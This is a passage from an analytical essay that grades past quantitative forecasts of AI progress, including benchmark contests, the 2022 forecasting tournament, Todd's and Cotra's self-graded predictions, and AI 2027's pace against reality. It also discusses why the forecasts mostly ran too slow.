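The underlying data are just as concentrated. Of the 71 measurements and other quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. The squares of the sources' shares add up to 0.542, and 1 divided by that is 1.85, so the record is about as diverse as one with two equal sources. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose detailed documentation made the audit possible. But having a second group time different people on different tasks would do more to test the trend than running another 50 models on METR's tasks.

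By the same reasoning, a forecaster who has already asked about one mathematics benchmark gains very little by asking about a second. It is more useful to add a question whose result could differ from the first, such as whether AI-designed enzymes work in the laboratory or whether companies let agents finish month-long projects unchecked. Spreading the questions over several years also helps, because a single new training method can affect all the results that fall in the same year.

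## What the record of past forecasts shows

Many numerical forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against actual results. Steinhardt's research group commissioned some of the earliest. In August 2021 the group offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

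| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU (academic exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead a model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

The best score on MATH was only 6.9% when the contest opened, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected it to rise to 52% by 2025. AI nearly reached that score three years early.

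That miss was so large because Minerva's 50.3% came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if it had resolved a day earlier. The forecasters also had little to gain, since prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide some forecast ranges could be. But Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that Steinhardt paid about $2,500, had no such limit and still thought there was only about a one-in-four chance of passing 50.3% by 2026.

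Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. MATH scores had been rising by 2.9 points a month, a pace that would have taken them to 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. The actual score was 69.6%. The median forecast was 74% on Metaculus and 64% on Hypermind.

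The plain extrapolation comes out even higher in log-odds, at 89%, so switching to that scale would not have improved it. Progress on MATH really did slow. On MMLU, Steinhardt also allowed for slower progress and forecast about 83%, but progress sped up and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Hypermind's median forecast was 72.5%, and the result was again far outside its range.

### GPT2030 at the halfway point

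Steinhardt's forecasts for GPT2030 have until 2030 to come true, so one that hasn't yet done so is still open.

| Forecast for 2030 | Position in December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold (Metaculus median: 2028) | gold standard in 2025, perfect scores in 2026 | met |
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving stated theorems | proofs of problems open for decades | met in substance |
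| Superhuman coding | beat every team at the university world finals | met for contests, open for other work |
| Superhuman hacking | 82% on professional competition tasks | open |
| Several days of human work without correction | possible when software can check the work | open for most work |
| Five times human speed | depends on the figure for human speed | untestable without an agreed figure |

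AI reached the olympiad gold standard about three years before the Metaculus date that Steinhardt cited. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. Steinhardt's broader mathematics forecast is harder to grade because its exact version was a contest against the San Diego mathematics faculty. The proofs of 2026 don't show who would win that contest, but they leave little doubt about the general claim.

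*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 coding agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. These jobs had unusually precise specifications. On everyday research engineering tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI's agents still failed more often than they succeeded, and many of their successes needed human help. The forecast that agents would work for several days without correction therefore remains unresolved for ordinary work.

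The hacking score comes from Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. The best AI score was 82% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. This score doesn't show how AI compares with the best human hackers under the same conditions.

For speed, Steinhardt put human thought at 380 words a minute, counting the fragments in which people think. In the same research, the figure is about 4,200 words a minute if those fragments are expanded into full sentences. A model that writes 1,900 words a minute is therefore five times as fast as a person by the first figure, but less than half as fast by the second.

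Some of the forecasts came true early for reasons Steinhardt didn't expect. He projected a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP for GPT2030, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a hundredth of that. Better algorithms and reinforcement learning produced much of the ability he had expected to come from compute.

### Superforecasters and experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 questions that have resolved, including four on AI.

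| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts would have given the combined result about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes are closely related, so the real difference is much smaller, but the experts' forecasts were more accurate on all four.

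Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. They were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters, for example, expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The tournament also recorded forecasters' reasons, and Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected those behind the forecasts of AI training costs and efficiency. One team argued that a 44-fold improvement is hard to sustain and that such rates "usually revert to the mean". Another said it reached its lower estimates by applying a modest multiplier to the cost of current projects. Superforecasters' growth rates for spending on the largest training run were 6% to 11% a year,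 compared with 34% to 91% in Epoch AI's extrapolation of past data.

### Todd's scorecard

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to 18 months.

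He grades himself too. Many of his forecasts came from LEAP, a panel on AI progress that he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | passed in April 2026 |
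| The same | Todd: 6 hours by the end of 2026 | on track in October |
| Work tasks done with AI help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of frontier companies | Todd: $225 billion by the end of 2026 | open, possibly too high |

Todd names two errors in his forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentage scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

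His FrontierMath forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much each error mattered. He expected 32% in 2026 and 97% in 2030, and the best reported score at the end of 2024 was 24%. A straight line in log-odds from 24% at the end of 2024 to 97% at the end of 2030 passes through about 60% at the end of 2026. Using the right scale would therefore have raised his 2026 forecast from 32% to about 60% without changing his 2030 forecast. In log-odds, that closes about a third of the gap to 94%, and the other two thirds came from expecting too slow a rate.

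### The mathematics survey

A survey in December 2024 asked over 1,000 AI researchers, all published at top conferences, when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. OpenAI published its computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey.

Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

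The typical researcher may have thought 2026 was possible even though the median forecast was 2054. Each answer summarizes a wide range of possible dates. The median alone doesn't show how much probability researchers gave to the next two years, but anyone who planned around 2054 would have prepared too late.

### Cotra's 24 hours

In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra went a little higher because recent progress might have been faster.

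Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

The 12-hour estimate alone is weak evidence for such a large change, because its interval ranges from almost no improvement over Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold improvement. The results on individual tasks are more convincing. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Given that result in February, a time horizon of only 24 hours in December is unlikely.

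Most of the error lies in the choice of trend. If Opus 4.5's five hours is the starting point, METR's three trends on its original tasks give very different horizons for the end of 2026:

| Data in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 21 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 27 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 64 hours |

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was close to the slowest. It may never be scored exactly, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable.

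Redwood Research made a similar mistake and corrected it. Its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projected that the length of tasks AIs can complete would double every 170 days, which put 80% reliability on month-long tasks four years away. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* drops an earlier expectation that progress in 2026 would be slightly slower than in 2025, and predicts that it will be considerably faster.

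Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 did better. They gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by December and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, so about five of the ten should be done by then. By 13 August, AI had done about three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, a publishable mathematics paper, although the quality of the writing remained in doubt. AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics and roughly on track in organising events, with no sign of it planning a wedding by itself. Planned Obsolescence puts the overall pace at 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

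### The pace multiplier

A forecast that describes a sequence of events can be partly right, with the events in roughly the right order but at the wrong speed. The pace multiplier measures this. It is actual speed divided by forecast speed, so for a single milestone:

pace multiplier = time the forecast allowed / time it took

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario with many figures that can be checked. For example, it predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the actual pace was about 0.33 times the predicted pace.

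Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

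The scenario has AI taking over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months and happen in August 2027. Both dates assume a constant pace, but the actual pace has varied.

The single figure also depends on several choices. For 2025, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error.

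The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. A scenario built on the most likely year can predict events too early even when the medians are about right, so a multiplier below 1 doesn't mean that the forecasters expected everything too soon.

The group's later forecasts moved in both directions. By January 2026 Kokotajlo expected full coding automation in 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date to mid-2028, partly because Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of five and a half. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the original scenario. Progress had been running at three quarters of the scenario's pace in July and was still behind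 on most measures, but by that estimate it was ahead on the measure that matters most for what follows.

Others cannot easily check that last comparison because, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's public report omits its evidence that compute growth did not cause the speed-up.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some of the best-known predictions about AI set dates that were much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" public predictions, had settled five by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025 came true. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents.

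Three of the four misses are about AI matching people at a whole job or at everything, and the fourth is about how widely people use it. The large underestimates mostly concern particular skills. Jaggedness would produce this pattern, because a whole job also depends on AI's weakest skills. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports a similar forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That forecast is still open.

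Forecasters can also overestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise. In one survey, 421 people predicted several scores for the end of 2025. Most belonged to a group that expects rapid progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.03 too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 0.57 too low |
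| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 1.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 0.55 too high |

Epoch AI judges the forecasters mostly right about benchmarks. They did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

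Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and total output by now. Todd agreed, although he expected much faster technical progress than most. Forecasts of no change are usually accurate for slow-moving quantities like these, so this success is weak evidence of whether the same people would notice a turning point. It does show that someone can be badly wrong about AI's capabilities and still be right about the economy a year or two ahead.

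### Why forecasts were too slow

Forecasters could have underestimated the pace of progress because they kept their predictions close to human ability, extrapolated too slow a trend, or misread percentage scores. The numbers can sometimes distinguish between these explanations.

Misreading percentages explains less of the forecasting error than one might expect. The Hypermind forecasters predicted 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% on MATH for the four years from 2022. In log-odds, those forecasts rise fairly steadily, by 0.5 to 0.9 a year, so the shape of their curve was sensible. But the actual rise by June 2022 was 2.6, about four times what they expected. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath suffered from the percentage error, but its slow rate of progress mattered more.

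The best-supported explanation for the low forecasts is that forecasters assumed too slow a trend. Cotra's forecast was too low even though it used time horizons, which have no percentage to misread and no maximum at human level. The superforecasters gave as a reason that they expected fast growth to return to normal. That assumption is often sound, and it gave Steinhardt the right answer for MATH in 2023. It failed when reasoning models sped up progress and the faster rate lasted.

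Some forecasters also started from out-of-date information. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, because many had missed that Minerva had already scored 50%. The revenue question in the 2025 survey gave forecasters a figure that was about four months old. Tripling the up-to-date figure would have given $19 billion instead of $14 billion, still far below the actual revenue.

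There is less evidence that forecasts were low because forecasters used human performance as a reference point. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he would be impressed if AI solved more than half of the MATH problems, and noted that most people would score below 50%. This suggests that he judged the problems' difficulty for AI partly by their difficulty for people. The 2054 median forecast for a Millennium Prize problem may have the same cause, since these problems are famous for defeating the best mathematicians. But an expectation of slow progress could also explain that date, as well as the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for olympiad gold.

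Researchers could separate these explanations by giving two randomly chosen groups the same AI scores and showing only one group where people fall on the scale. If that group's forecasts levelled off near the human scores and the other group's didn't, seeing the human scores would be the cause. The existing record can't show this, because forecasters knew roughly how well people do.

The record also comes almost entirely from a period when progress sped up, and forecasts that extend past trends will underestimate progress in such a period. Many forecasts about mathematics and coding missed for the same reason, which was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Those misses are good evidence that forecasters failed to foresee one big change, but weaker evidence that they will always underestimate progress.

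### Who chose the questions

The same period can look like one of hype or of underestimation, depending on which forecasts someone grades. AI Forecast Ledger picks predictions that got attention, which are mostly dramatic ones, so it is no surprise that 80% of the settled ones failed. Todd's scorecard relies more on benchmarks, which researchers usually build around tasks that AI does badly, leaving a lot of room for scores to rise.

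Steinhardt's group had created both MATH and MMLU. The organisers of the 2025 survey chose questions to track one view of the future, in which AI research automates itself. Cotra picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and acknowledges that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Todd, Cotra, Steinhardt and the *AI 2027* forecasters all graded their own work. They were candid about their errors, but self-grading leaves room for judgement in unclear cases. Cotra also had help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, which gave different answers on whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Fable's answer was that this had probably happened undocumented, while Sol's was that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but graded the forecast as unclear.

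The 2022 tournament is the strongest part of the record. Its organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers, included subjects other than AI, and reported the results of every question that had resolved. They also found almost no connection between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on the long-term risk from AI. The next set of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether artificial general intelligence will exist by then. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
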